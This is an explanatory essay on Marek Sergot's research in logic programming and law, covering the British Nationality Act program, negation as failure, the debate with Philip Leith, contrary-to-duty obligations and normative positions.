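# Marek Sergot: computational logic and law at Imperial College London

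## Who is Marek Sergot, and how did he come to work on logic and law?

Marek Sergot is an emeritus professor in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. Since 1979 he has worked on writing laws, regulations and other norms in logic so that a computer can use them to answer questions about particular cases. Two papers from 1986 established his reputation. In one, he and five colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a computer program. In the other, he and the logician Robert Kowalski set out the event calculus, a method of reasoning about time in which events start and end the periods during which facts hold. In the 1990s he moved towards deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), working with Andrew Jones and Henry Prakken. Later, with Alexander Artikis and Jeremy Pitt, he studied groups of computer programs that are subject to rules and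 may break them.

Sergot came to logic and law from mathematics. According to a biographical note from the early 1990s on the University of Namur's website, he graduated in mathematics from Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1973, finished a postgraduate course in applied mathematics there in 1974, and then went into mathematical modelling. He did that work in the engineering industry, according to Stanford Law School's 2021 speaker page, *Marek Sergot*. In 1979 he joined the logic programming group that Kowalski had founded at Imperial.

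### Kowalski and logic programming

Kowalski, an American, had come to Imperial from Edinburgh in January 1975. He knew a great deal of logic but, by his own account, not much computing. In the Archives of IT interview *Bob Kowalski* (2020), he recalls that people objected to his appointment because he knew so little computing, and says he has to agree with them.

Kowalski brought an answer to a dispute over the use of logic in artificial intelligence. Around 1969, researchers at MIT had begun to attack this use, arguing that a machine needs procedures that tell it what to do and that a stock of true statements will never solve an interesting problem. Kowalski came to think that the same rule could be both a statement and a procedure. He worked this out partly on visits to Alain Colmerauer in Marseille in 1971 and 1972. In the summer of 1972, Colmerauer's side of the work produced Prolog,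 which is still the best-known logic programming language.

A logic program is a set of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions", together with plain facts. Here is a very small one, for a library:

- X may borrow if X is a member and not (X has an overdue book)
- Ann is a member
- Ben is a member
- Ben has an overdue book

Read as logic, the first line states who may borrow. Prolog uses it as a procedure. If someone types the question "may Ann borrow?", Prolog searches for a rule whose conclusion matches, finds the first line, and substitutes Ann for X. It then has two smaller questions to answer, whether Ann is a member and whether it is *not* the case that she has an overdue book. A matching fact shows that she is a member. For the second question, Prolog tries to prove that she does have an overdue book, and when every attempt fails, it treats the "not" as established. So Ann may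 borrow. For Ben, the same proof succeeds, so the "not" fails and so does the whole question. If someone instead asks "who may borrow?", leaving X open, Prolog goes through the members and returns Ann.

Working from the question back to the facts is called backward reasoning, though the rules can also run forwards, from the facts to whatever follows from them. The treatment of "not" is called negation as failure. It counts a statement as false if the program cannot prove it, which is a strong assumption because failing to prove something does not generally show that it is false. The standard example, also used in Kowalski's *A Short Story of My Life and Work* (2002), is a railway timetable. If the timetable shows no train at a given hour, there is no train, because everyone takes the timetable to be complete. Keith Clark, who later joined Kowalski at Imperial, gave the idea a logical basis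 in 1977. When each "if" in the program is read as, roughly, "if and only if", a search that fails after finitely many steps has much the same structure as an ordinary proof that the statement is false.

A lot therefore depends on whether the computer's information is complete. A library's records of its own loans probably are, but applying a law usually requires facts about people's lives, and no computer starts with a full list of those.

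### LEGOL, query-the-user and APES

Sergot came to law through LEGOL, a language that Ronald Stamper at the London School of Economics had designed for writing legislation as formal rules that a computer could apply to tables of data. In 1980 Sergot reinterpreted LEGOL as logic programming. A row in a database table is a fact ("Ann is a member"), and an instruction for computing one table from others amounts to a rule, with the new table as the conclusion and the old ones as the conditions. Kowalski's group was interested in this correspondence between databases and logic programs quite apart from law. If LEGOL rules were essentially logic programs, statutes could be written in Prolog or something like it, without a special language.

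Sergot published his paper on LEGOL in 1982. His publication list at Imperial College London also includes a more general paper from that year on the prospects for representing the law as logic programs.

The next contribution dealt with the missing facts. In ordinary Prolog, if the library program contains no line about whether Ann is a member, the query fails and Ann can't borrow her book. Sergot's "query-the-user" facility, which he published in 1983, treats the user as another source of facts. When the reasoning reaches a condition that the program cannot settle but the user might know about, the system asks the user and treats the answer as if it had been in the program. The programmer doesn't have to write a questionnaire, because the rules determine what to ask and when. The user sees only questions that matter to the case, since a line of reasoning that has already failed generates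 no more of them. *The Scientific Contribution of Marek Sergot*, a survey of his work by Barker, Jones and colleagues, describes the exchange as symmetric because the person and the computer can each ask and answer questions.

With Peter Hammond, Sergot built this into a product called APES. It was an expert-system shell, a program that supplies the reasoning and dialogue while the buyer writes the rules for a particular subject. APES added the query-the-user facility to Prolog, along with explanations that showed users which rules and facts had led to a conclusion. Hammond and Sergot sold it through their own small company, Logic Based Systems Ltd. According to the Namur note, more than 1,000 sites around the world had APES. That figure very likely comes from Sergot himself, and some of those sites may never have had a working system, but it is a large number for a research group's software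 in the 1980s.

The nationality program ran on APES, as did a version of the Indian central government's pension rules, which Sergot wrote with two Indian colleagues and published in 1991. Another APES application was GLIMPSE, a front end that helped people use the statistics package GLIM. GLIMPSE also showed that the approach had limitations, and Barker and colleagues say that Sergot and Kostas Stathis got around them by developing a different model of interaction that treats a session with a computer as a game with moves.

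He also worked on the theory of negation, and wrote a 1986 paper on "negation as inconsistency" with Dov Gabbay, a logician who held a visiting fellowship with the group from 1983. In this approach, the programmer lists, alongside the rules, statements that must not come out true. "Not P" holds if adding P to the program would produce a statement on the list. This gives a positive reason for rejecting P, whereas negation as failure relies only on an unsuccessful search for a proof of P.

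### The Fifth Generation and Alvey

The group was growing fast during this time and not getting on with its neighbours. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation Project, a ten-year plan to overtake IBM by building highly parallel computers for artificial intelligence. The planners chose logic programming for the core language. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski (1982) welcomed this choice as recognition of what the field could do for databases and software specification as well as AI. The planners also invited Britain, France and Germany to take part, but all three governments declined.

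Britain set up its own programme, named after John Alvey, the research director at British Telecom who chaired the committee behind it. Kowalski, though not yet a full professor, was the most senior academic in the country arguing for logic programming. He recalls that the committee's recommendations singled out virtually every area of computing except his, which got "hardly a mention". The Alvey Programme gave logic programming a share only after a good deal more argument, but then the money arrived all at once. By around 1985 the Imperial group had about 50 people, including students and support staff, on thirteen three-year grants.

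Kowalski now thinks that he and his allies were partly to blame for the trouble. Some of them had argued that Britain should follow Japan and concentrate on logic programming at the expense of other areas, which he calls "a big mistake". His colleagues in the department wanted the government to back mainstream software engineering and formal methods. The logic programmers wanted to become a separate entity, but the department, he says, "wanted to keep us in our place". In the autumn of 1987 he took six months' leave to get away from the dispute. This is Kowalski's account, and the software engineers might describe these events differently.

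In 1997 the college's rector made Kowalski head of department. Kowalski tried to run it by a few agreed rules that would apply to friends and enemies alike, but people preferred to bargain. When told to move to a smaller office, they would offer to teach an extra course if they could keep the big one. He retired in 1999 and has since conceded, in the Archives of IT interview, that their approach was "a legitimate logic as well".

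Sergot seems to have fared much better in the Alvey years, judging by his grants. Kowalski's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists Sergot as joint holder of four Alvey grants, two of them directly about law. One paid for two research assistants on "logic for representing legislation". The other, which ran from 1984 to 1989 with three assistants, belonged to a consortium that was to apply expert systems to large organisations whose main work is administering legislation, with the Department of Health and Social Security as the test case.

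Trevor Bench-Capon, later a leading figure in AI and law, was working for that department at the time and describes how it began in a short memoir, *Marek Sergot*. The consortium had civil servants, sociologists, consultants and a man who had done the soldering on an early commercial computer, and Bench-Capon recalls that hardly any of them knew anything about AI. They asked Imperial for help, and Kowalski and Sergot came and told them to formalise the legislation in Prolog. About six months later Bench-Capon moved to Imperial as a research assistant on the project and shared an office with Sergot.

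### Lecturer, professor, emeritus

Sergot became a lecturer in 1985. No public source settles whether he ever took a doctorate. Kowalski calls him a PhD student in both the memoir and the interview, and the CV lists him under PhD supervision, with the title "The Formalisation of Legal reasoning". But his entry is one of only three, out of eighteen, without a year, and the Namur note, which goes through his education degree by degree, doesn't mention a doctorate. Kowalski also uses the word "student" loosely. He says that Keith Clark, who is on the same list, was mostly somebody he could put down on paper as a student.

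By the time of the department's research report for 2000–2002, Imperial College London's *Computational Logic Group*, Sergot was leading the group, and Kowalski was a member. Sergot later held a chair in computational logic, but the years of his appointment and retirement do not seem to be on public record. Kowalski's CV lists Sergot as a professor in July 2015 and the Stanford page lists him as emeritus in 2021, so he presumably retired between those dates, though CV entries about other people's jobs tend to be out of date. He has kept publishing, and the MaRDI portal's *Marek Sergot* lists a paper from October 2024 on causation in the logic of action.

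From the early 2000s to 2013 he also published in bioinformatics, mostly with biologists and medical researchers. The papers closest to his other work used logic to propose gene interactions that would explain experimental data, and formal argumentation to capture how experts judge predictions of protein structure.

Sergot did a fair amount of the organising in the research communities he had helped to start. He was programme chairman of the Third International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, at Oxford in 1991, and programme co-chairman, with Andrew Jones, of the second international workshop on deontic logic in computer science. When the Namur note was written, he was vice-president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law.

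For Sergot's sixtieth birthday, in 2012, five former students and collaborators edited a Festschrift, *Logic Programs, Norms and Action*. dblp's *60. Birthday* lists nineteen technical papers in five parts, from logic programming to computer security, plus Bench-Capon's memoir and the survey by Barker and colleagues. The memoir and the survey are specific and not always flattering, although a birthday volume is an unlikely place for detached assessment and several of the survey's contributors had written papers with him.

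On his teaching, Bench-Capon is the best witness. For three years he sat in the corner of their office while Sergot supervised students, and he regards this as more or less equivalent to the computer science PhD he never took. He remembers patience and not many words. The example he gives is from a golf course in Vancouver, where Sergot watched him hook the ball on three holes running, told him on the fourth to turn his right hand through 45 degrees, and left it at that. The ball went straight. (Later in the same anecdote Sergot shows off his own full swing, and the club flies backwards over his head.)

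Bench-Capon also faults Sergot's punctuality and productivity. Anyone meeting Sergot could turn up half an hour late and would probably still have to wait. When Bench-Capon was editing a book on legal applications, he asked Sergot for a survey chapter only because he knew it was already written, but it was still the last to arrive. Sergot had put it in the post at 11.30 one morning and taken it out again at 11.45 because, he said, "I thought some of the round brackets should be square".

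Barker and colleagues describe the same habit more seriously. They say Sergot drops ideas and drafts that fall short of what he wants, which has left a large amount of unpublished material, much of it essentially finished except for a formal link to some obscure earlier work or one more implementation. An outsider can't check how much there is or how good it is. He often presents unpublished work in talks, and other authors borrow from it. According to the survey, the ideas usually lose much of their appeal when this happens.

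## How did the British Nationality Act become a computer program, and what did critics say?

The British Nationality Act 1981 came into force on 1 January 1983. It created several new classes of citizenship and ended the old rule that almost anyone born on British soil was British. Chris Moss, another logic programmer, suggested that the Imperial group try writing the Act as a logic program. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) say they hoped that spelling out the definitions might clarify the controversy around the Act, but that they chose it mainly for practical reasons. It was fairly self-contained, and so new that there were no court decisions yet on how to read it.

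In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic without expert legal help. Most of what she left out concerned amendments to other laws, repeals, offences and decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. This produced about 500 rules, too many for the small computers that ran Prolog at the time. The group spent most of October and November trying to save memory, and by December about 150 rules, on how people acquire British citizenship, were running on a machine with 128 kilobytes. The group estimated that 512 kilobytes would hold the whole Act. Such machines were on sale by the time they wrote the paper, but the group had moved on to other laws and hadn't tried it.

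### Is Peter a British citizen?

Section 1(1) makes a person born in the UK after the Act's commencement a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the UK. Slightly simplified, the rules look like this:

- X acquires citizenship on date D by section 1(1) if X was born in the UK on D, and D is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and X has a qualifying parent on D
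- X has a qualifying parent on D if P is a parent of X and P is a British citizen on D
- X has a qualifying parent on D if P is a parent of X and P is settled in the UK on D

Under another rule, someone who has acquired citizenship still has it on a later date if they are alive then and have not lost it in between.

The paper's worked example is a boy called Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983. The user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984, under any section of the Act. The program works backwards from that question, and APES asks the user for any facts the rules can't supply. It asks when Peter was born, whether he died before the date in question, whether he was born in the UK and who his father is. At the last question, the user types "why" instead of answering, and the program prints the chain of rules it is following: a father is a parent, a parent who was a British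 citizen on 3 May 1983 would qualify, and a qualifying parent would make Peter a citizen from birth.

Peter's father, William, was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1), so he must have become a citizen some other way. The program applies section 11(1), which made existing citizens of the UK and Colonies British citizens at commencement if they had the right of abode in the UK. The user confirms that William met both conditions on 31 December 1982. After checking that Peter has not renounced his citizenship or lost it under section 40, the program reports that he is a citizen by section 1(1). It never prompts the user for information about his mother, because one qualifying parent is enough. The user can then type "how" to see the rule behind the answer and its four conditions, and "how 2" to see the reasoning for the second condition.

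The program asks some silly questions. It asks whether anyone found William abandoned as a newborn, although the section on abandoned infants only applies from 1983, when he was 30. Sergot and colleagues admit that the order of the rules affects the dialogue and that they put little effort into improving it.

### Why later sections broke earlier rules

The first version of the rule for section 1(1) concluded only that X is a British citizen. This was inadequate for section 1(3), which lets a child born in the UK register as a citizen if a parent later becomes a citizen or settles there, but only if the child is not already a citizen under section 1(1) or 1(2). The program therefore had to record when someone became a citizen and under which section. The Act doesn't say when a child becomes a citizen under section 1(1), so the group assumed that it happens at birth.

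The rules about parents needed more revision. The group added a few rules for section 48, which covers children whose parent died before they were born, and made a small adjustment for section 50(9), which makes a man the "father" only of his legitimate children. But under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so a man may become the child's father, for the purposes of the Act, years after the birth. The group therefore had to change "P is a parent of X" to "P is a parent of X on date D", along with every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, the group found that how easy a change was depended largely on luck.

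They concede that this trial and error would be bad practice in ordinary programming. They defend it by comparing the translation of a statute to choosing the axioms of a mathematical theory. A mathematician can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but has no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves. This is a reasonable answer, but they worked without a lawyer, who could at least have checked the axioms against the Act.

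### The abandoned infant

Section 1(2) is about a newborn found abandoned in the UK. Often nobody knows where such a child was born or who the parents are, so the section treats the child as born in the UK to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The part about parents becomes a condition with two negations:

- not (X was not born to a qualifying parent)

In ordinary logic the two negations cancel out. The child would then need a proven qualifying parent, which is just what a foundling can't supply. The outer "not" therefore has to mean that nobody has shown the statement in brackets, which is negation as failure. The inner "not" has to mean that the child really had no qualifying parent. Prolog has only negation as failure, so suppose it uses that for both, and that the parents are unknown:

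1. The program tries to prove that the child has a qualifying parent. It knows of no parents at all, so it fails.
2. It treats this failure as establishing that the child was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The outer "not" requires that this statement can't be established, so the whole condition fails.
4. The program does not make the child a citizen under section 1(2).

The section is meant to help the child when facts about the parents are unknown, but here that lack of knowledge has counted as evidence against the child.

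Negation as failure concludes "not P" when the program fails to show P, but here the program needs to conclude P when it fails to show "not P". Sergot and colleagues handled this by replacing the inner negation with an equivalent positive statement. "Not born in the UK" was easy to replace with "born outside the UK". For the parents, they wrote a rule that the child was not born to a qualifying parent if F is the father, M is the mother, and neither F nor M qualified at the time of the birth. The program can apply this rule only when it knows who both parents are. If either is unknown, the proof fails, the outer "not" succeeds, and the program concludes that the child is a citizen.

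The problem is that "F did not qualify" is another negative statement, meaning that F was neither a British citizen nor settled in the UK. The group could in principle have worked through the whole Act and defined every way of failing to be a citizen, but there were too many possibilities. They made the program ask the user instead, who can run a separate consultation about each parent if necessary. They call this "not entirely satisfactory", but the question comes up only when both parents have been identified, which is presumably uncommon with abandoned babies.

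The exercise also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are later found and neither qualified, the conclusion that the child is British must be withdrawn. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this and thought the drafters had not anticipated it.

Negative statements elsewhere in the Act needed different treatment. *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski's 1989 paper, examines section 40, on taking citizenship away. Two subsections set out when the Secretary of State may do this. Subsection (5) forbids it unless he is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for the person to remain a citizen. If all three were written as separate rules, the program might derive both that the Secretary of State may deprive someone of citizenship and that he may not. Kowalski treats subsection (5) as an integrity constraint, a database term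 for a statement that must hold whatever the data. He then eliminates it by adding the public-good test to the conditions of the two permissive rules. The program still gives the right answer, but it no longer contains a separate rule for subsection (5).

### What the program left to people

The Act doesn't define some of its terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Legal philosophers call this open texture, meaning that a general term has clear cases but there will always be borderline ones that its wording doesn't settle. The group's simple solution was to assume that a vague condition holds and include it in the answer, so that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. They deliberately left out rules of thumb based on past cases. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by a European research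 project on law and computing, points out that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms with authority, and that a user may settle them differently. In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), Kowalski and Sergot argue that programs holding several conflicting readings of the same law would be better than a single fixed reading for advising citizens and testing proposed legislation.

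Counterfactual conditions were mostly tedious to program. One clause covers people who would have become citizens had they lived. In general it is very hard to say what would have happened if someone had lived, but the drafters probably only wanted to avoid writing out a long list of conditions. The group wrote out the list, with one set of rules for people alive at commencement and another for people who had died but otherwise met the requirements. Discretion was easier to program. Where the Secretary of State may extend a limit of twelve months to six years, the program has a second rule with the extra condition that he decides to do so.

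Sergot and colleagues say they were applying written rules mechanically to individual cases, not simulating legal reasoning. They had tried the program on a limited number of real and imaginary people and never intended to develop it into a finished system. They hoped the approach would help with drafting, because writing a draft law as a program can reveal its consequences before Parliament passes it. Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act made a similar point when the group showed them the program in January 1984.

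### Philip Leith's attack

Philip Leith published "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming" in *The Computer Journal* in 1986. He had been an early convert to legal expert systems and had worked on one for welfare law, but then lost faith and moved to a law school. Leith (2010) recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that his doctoral thesis had dismissed logic programming in a page or two and that his examiners made him deal with it properly. One of them was Ronald Stamper, whose LEGOL had brought Sergot to law. The additional work became the 1986 paper, which was so strident that the journal distanced itself from it. Leith calls the 2010 article "something of a re-run of the old arguments".

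Leith's main objection is that law is not a stock of rules with an agreed meaning, because the meaning shifts as lawyers argue against each other. The barristers he interviewed with John Morison valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the law's content. One said that you could virtually tell the result of a case from knowing which judge would hear it. Leith asks his readers to imagine two people in court, each waving a computer printout in their favour.

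The group had already conceded most of this in the 1986 paper. They chose the Act partly because there was no case law, left the vague terms open, and said legal reasoning was a much harder problem. But they also claimed that, with legislation, the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts is "almost entirely absent", since the law is already written down. Leith's interviews count against that claim, because much of what a lawyer knows is not in the statute.

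His argument about logic is weaker. He points out that logicians dispute whether the "if … then" of formal logic means the same as the ordinary phrase, and complains that the Imperial group never justified using it. He also wrongly calls their rules counterfactuals. The dispute over "if … then" makes little difference to a program that only goes from satisfied conditions to a conclusion. The difference between "if" and "only if" does matter, because negation as failure assumes that the program lists every way of becoming a citizen. Sergot and colleagues admit that finding every relevant provision is notoriously difficult in law. Here the drafters had helped, as Kowalski noticed, because section 37(4) rules out holding British citizenship or the other statuses defined in the Act except under the Act.

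Leith is more convincing when he says that nobody had found out what users needed. The 1986 paper suggests uses, from payroll systems to airline refunds, but reports no study of potential users. He also has a point about the hype. He quotes Kowalski claiming in 1980 that first-order logic was the only language suitable for representing information. The 1986 paper is far more modest and allows that other formalisms might do as well. Leith also quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that "we failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises".

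The argument reached *The Guardian*, which ran a piece by B. Bloomfield on 28 March 1987 and an answer from Kowalski on 16 April. Sergot replied to Leith in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski. According to Leith, Sergot said that he had been wrong on most or all counts. Leith complains that the portrait lacks an honest account of logic programming's later decline. Routen and Bench-Capon gave a more useful reply, although to other critics, in *Hierarchical formalizations* (1991). They say that nobody they know of thinks deduction is the whole of legal reasoning. A program can show users what follows from the rules, and what they do with that information is a separate matter.

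Some critics also accused the group of racism. Kowalski says they assumed the British government had paid for the work to further its racist policies, and that he eventually wrote to *The Guardian* to try to clear the group's names. He gives no date, so this may or may not be the April 1987 piece. The 1986 paper names the Science and Engineering Research Council, the usual public funder of university science, as its source of support. It mentions the Home Office only as the audience for a demonstration, months after Sadri had finished the translation.

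### Larger laws

The Nationality Act was short and well written, and the Imperial group knew that this made it an easy case. In April 1986 they started on Supplementary Benefit, the payment for people whose other income did not meet their needs. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues presented the first results in 1987, in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*. The law filled some 600 pages, about 120 of them on who was entitled to benefit. Two people with no previous experience covered an estimated 90% of that part in around two months, with some 450 rules. Bench-Capon and colleagues warn that such figures are "largely meaningless", since a fast translation may have passed over the hard problems.

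Cross-referencing was the worst of these problems. Under one regulation, people count as in full-time work if they work at least 35 hours a week, with an exception for some self-employed people who are "working within the meaning of" the same provision. Translated directly, the definition depends on itself and the program loops. Removing the circularity by logic leaves an exception that nobody can satisfy. The group had to decide that the phrase meant one thing here and another in a later passage, and they could not be sure they had caught every similar case.

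Under another regulation, whether an instalment of money counts as capital depends on a £3,000 limit for the claimant's total capital. With two instalments, the treatment of each can depend on the treatment of the other, so more than one total may fit the rule. The official manual for benefit clerks didn't settle this either, apparently because the situation never arose.

The manual did settle other questions, such as who counted as a "severely disabled person" under the law. It told clerks that this meant someone entitled to certain other benefits, so they only had to look up the claimant's record. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that any practical system needs more than the legislation contains. This is fairly close to Leith's view, although they proposed keeping a neutral translation of the law at the centre and adding different material for clerks and for people advising claimants.

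The approach spread mainly to countries whose law consists largely of written codes. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, lists projects in Italy, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and explains that rules suited their legal systems better than American law, which relies more on past decisions. She also says ten years' experience had shown that simple deduction worked only for clear cases. India's Department of Electronics adopted the method for import policy and pensions. Bajaj, Dubash and Kowalski (1990) report on the pension rules in *Central government pension rules as a logic program*, and Sergot also worked on these rules in a 1991 paper.

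CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, gave its first annual prize to Kowalski, Sadri and Sergot in April 2021 for their work on the Nationality Act (CodeX, 2021). Its research director, Michael Genesereth, said that their paper's influence could still be seen in rule-based systems for medical diagnosis and fraud protection. This seems to overstate the paper's influence on medical systems, since the rule-based program MYCIN was already recommending antibiotics in the 1970s.

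Kowalski has since developed Logical English, a way of writing logic programs as restricted English sentences that a computer can run. *LE for LA*, a paper about using the language for legal applications, includes section 1(1) of the Nationality Act as an example that runs on a website.

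## How did he analyse obligation, violation and legal power?

The Nationality Act program didn't need a symbol for "ought" because it worked out who was a citizen, and nobody can violate a definition of citizenship. Other laws impose obligations, which people sometimes violate. By the early 1990s, researchers in AI and law had not agreed on whether a computer needs deontic logic to represent such laws or whether ordinary rules are enough.

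Sergot took up this question in a 1992 article with Andrew Jones, a philosopher at the University of Oslo. *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (Jones and Sergot, 1995) is a later version that also covers the design of computer systems. They argue that deontic logic matters as soon as a system has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is. They thought other researchers had paid too much attention to the wording of statutes, since a section full of "shall" and "must" may only define terms.

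Their main example was the library regulations at Imperial, which require borrowers to return books by the due date. If a program includes "every borrower returns every book on time" as an integrity constraint, the first overdue book contradicts the program. Removing the statement removes the contradiction, but the program can then no longer detect that the borrower has done something wrong. A programmer could add an ordinary rule, "X is in breach if X has an overdue book", which is probably enough for calculating fines. It is less adequate when the system has to work out what follows from an obligation, or whether two obligations conflict. The regulations became a stock example, and van Kralingen and co-authors (1999) used an extended version to illustrate a method for building legal knowledge systems.

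### "Ought" and "brings it about"

Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O(A) means "it is obligatory that A", and P(A), "it is permitted that A", means that not-A is not obligatory. The standard version imagines all the ways the world could be and marks some of them as ideal. O(A) is true if A holds in every ideal world. Two principles follow:

- If A logically implies B, then O(A) implies O(B).
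- O(A) and O(not A) cannot both be true.

Laws usually place obligations on somebody, so Sergot and Jones also used an operator from the philosophy of action. E(a, F) means "agent a brings it about that F". If a brings it about that F, then F is true. The operator doesn't specify how a did it or whether a meant to. If R is "the book is back by the due date" and b is the borrower, b's obligation becomes O(E(b, R)). Strictly, this means it ought to be the case that b brings about the book's return. Sergot acknowledges in *Normative Positions* that philosophers dispute whether this is the same as saying that b ought to bring it about.

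### The white fence

Jones and Sergot had recommended deontic logic for dealing with violations, but the standard version deals with them badly. The trouble comes from contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force when someone has violated another obligation. A well-known example is James Forrester's gentle murderer, from 1984: you must not kill, but if you do kill, you must kill gently. Sergot worked on the problem with Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, used a less bloody example, about the regulations for a holiday cottage:

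- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.

These are perfectly sensible instructions. Now suppose that the owner has put up a fence:

1. The first rule gives O(there is no fence).
2. There is a fence, so the second rule gives O(there is a white fence).
3. A white fence is a fence, so O(there is a fence) follows.
4. O(there is no fence) and O(there is a fence) cannot both be true, so the regulations contradict themselves.

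Putting the condition inside the obligation, as in O(if there is a fence, it is white), doesn't help. In standard logic, "there is no fence" implies every statement that begins "if there is a fence". The first rule alone would therefore make it obligatory that any fence is white, and also that any fence is purple.

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* (1997), consider several other repairs. Some logicians separate the time of the violation from the time of the second duty, but the murderer kills and kills gently at the same moment. Others separate acts from states of affairs, but killing and killing gently are both acts, and both fence rules are about states. Another repair is to drop the principle used in step 3. There are independent reasons to drop it, since it implies that if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. Prakken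 and Sergot want to keep at least a restricted form, because someone told not to kill must surely be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling.

A logic programmer would probably be tempted by another repair, which is to treat the second rule as an exception to the first. Negation as failure makes exceptions easy to write: there must be no fence, unless there is a fence. But nobody could ever violate that rule. Prakken and Sergot bring out the mistake by adding a real exception:

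- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong, because the ban doesn't apply there. An owner inland who puts up a white fence has complied with the second rule but broken the first, and must pay any fine for breaking it. A logic that lets the second rule defeat the first can't distinguish these two cases. This seems to me decisive against any account on which a violated duty lapses.

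Their own proposal makes each obligation relative to a context, meaning the facts that a person treats as settled when deciding what to do. The murderer deciding how to kill takes the killing for granted. The lawmaker can anticipate this choice without accepting it, and so can still forbid the killing while regulating how it is done. "No fence" is then an obligation when all possible worlds are considered, and "white fence" is an obligation given that there is a fence. The 1997 paper builds this on a family of logics from Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, which rank worlds from better to worse. For the cottage, worlds without a fence come first, those with a white fence second, and those with any other fence last. Both obligations hold without contradiction because the best worlds overall have no fence, while the best among those with a fence have a white one.

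Deciding which other duties carry over into the context is harder. Suppose there is a general duty not to offer people cigarettes, and someone adds the rule "if you kill, offer a cigarette first". If this only describes the best of the worlds in which you kill, it is consistent with the general duty. But a lawmaker who wants killers to stay as close as possible to ideal behaviour has to respect the ban on offering cigarettes, which has nothing to do with killing. The duty not to kill is different because the context already assumes its violation. The 1996 system had a principle for carrying over unrelated duties, but Prakken and Sergot admit that it produced some undesirable conclusions. In 1997 they concluded that the Hansson-Lewis logics need extending to capture even basic contrary-to-duty reasoning, and that the usual techniques can't do this. They sketched a solution in which new information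 can overturn earlier conclusions, but a second duty still never cancels the first.

Critics object more generally that logics of this kind make "given that there is a fence, there ought to be a fence" a logical truth, because the best worlds with a fence all have a fence. The same is true of "given that you kill, you ought to kill", which sounds worse. Treating the condition as a context softens the objection, because the context only records what the agent takes as settled, but it also moves O somewhat away from the ordinary meaning of "ought".

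Van der Torre and Tan, in *Contextual Deontic Logic*, offer a rival account in which an obligation has a condition and an "unless" clause. They model the clause on Raymond Reiter's default rules, which allow a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts a stated assumption. They claim to solve only "certain aspects" of the paradoxes. Kowalski also returned to the problem with Ken Satoh in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (2018). They use no deontic operator. A ban on fences becomes the goal of having either no fence or a less than ideal situation, together with a preference for no fence. This keeps the ranking of better and worse outcomes but moves it outside the logic. If their approach works, Jones and Sergot were right that a system must separate the ideal from the actual, but the system doesn't need an operator for "ought" to do so.

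The examples have lasted better than the 1996 system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* cites the paper as a source for versions of the puzzle and sorts the attempted solutions into five groups.

### Seven positions

"Permitted", "obligatory" and "forbidden" are also too coarse for many rules. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used "right" for several different relations between people. If I have a right that you pay me, you have a duty to pay, whereas a right to walk across your field, if it is a privilege, means only that I have no duty to keep off. From the 1950s onwards the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger tried to make such distinctions exact by listing every possible case, and Lars Lindahl refined the list in 1977.

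Take one agent, a, and one state of affairs, F. There are three possibilities. Agent a can bring about F, bring about not-F, or do neither. No two of these can be true together, since F and not-F can't both hold, and there is no fourth. Each of the three is either permitted or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. One of them forbids all three, so that a violates the rules whatever happens, and the logic excludes it. That leaves seven, here with Lindahl's numbering:

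| Position | Bring about F | Bring about not-F | Do neither | What it means for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | yes | yes | yes | Free to do any of the three |
| T2 | yes | no | yes | May bring about F or leave it alone |
| T3 | yes | yes | no | Must settle it, one way or the other |
| T4 | no | yes | yes | May bring about not-F or leave it alone |
| T5 | yes | no | no | Must bring about F |
| T6 | no | no | yes | Must stay out of it |
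| T7 | no | yes | no | Must bring about not-F |

Sergot's example of T3 is a judge who may send a prisoner to prison or see to it that the prisoner does not go, but must do one or the other. Kanger's original list had only six positions because it did not separate T1 from T3, so it would have put this judge in the same position as someone who was free to do neither.

Two agents, each in one of seven positions, make 49 pairs, of which 35 are consistent. (If a must bring about F, for instance, b can't have a duty to bring about not-F.) But some rules apply to people jointly. Two neighbours may have a joint obligation that one or other of them puts up a fence, although neither individually has to. To cover this, Lindahl considered combinations of acts. Three options for each neighbour make nine combinations, but two are impossible because one neighbour would bring about the fence and the other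 its absence. A position is defined by which of the remaining seven are permitted, and at least one must be, so there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions.

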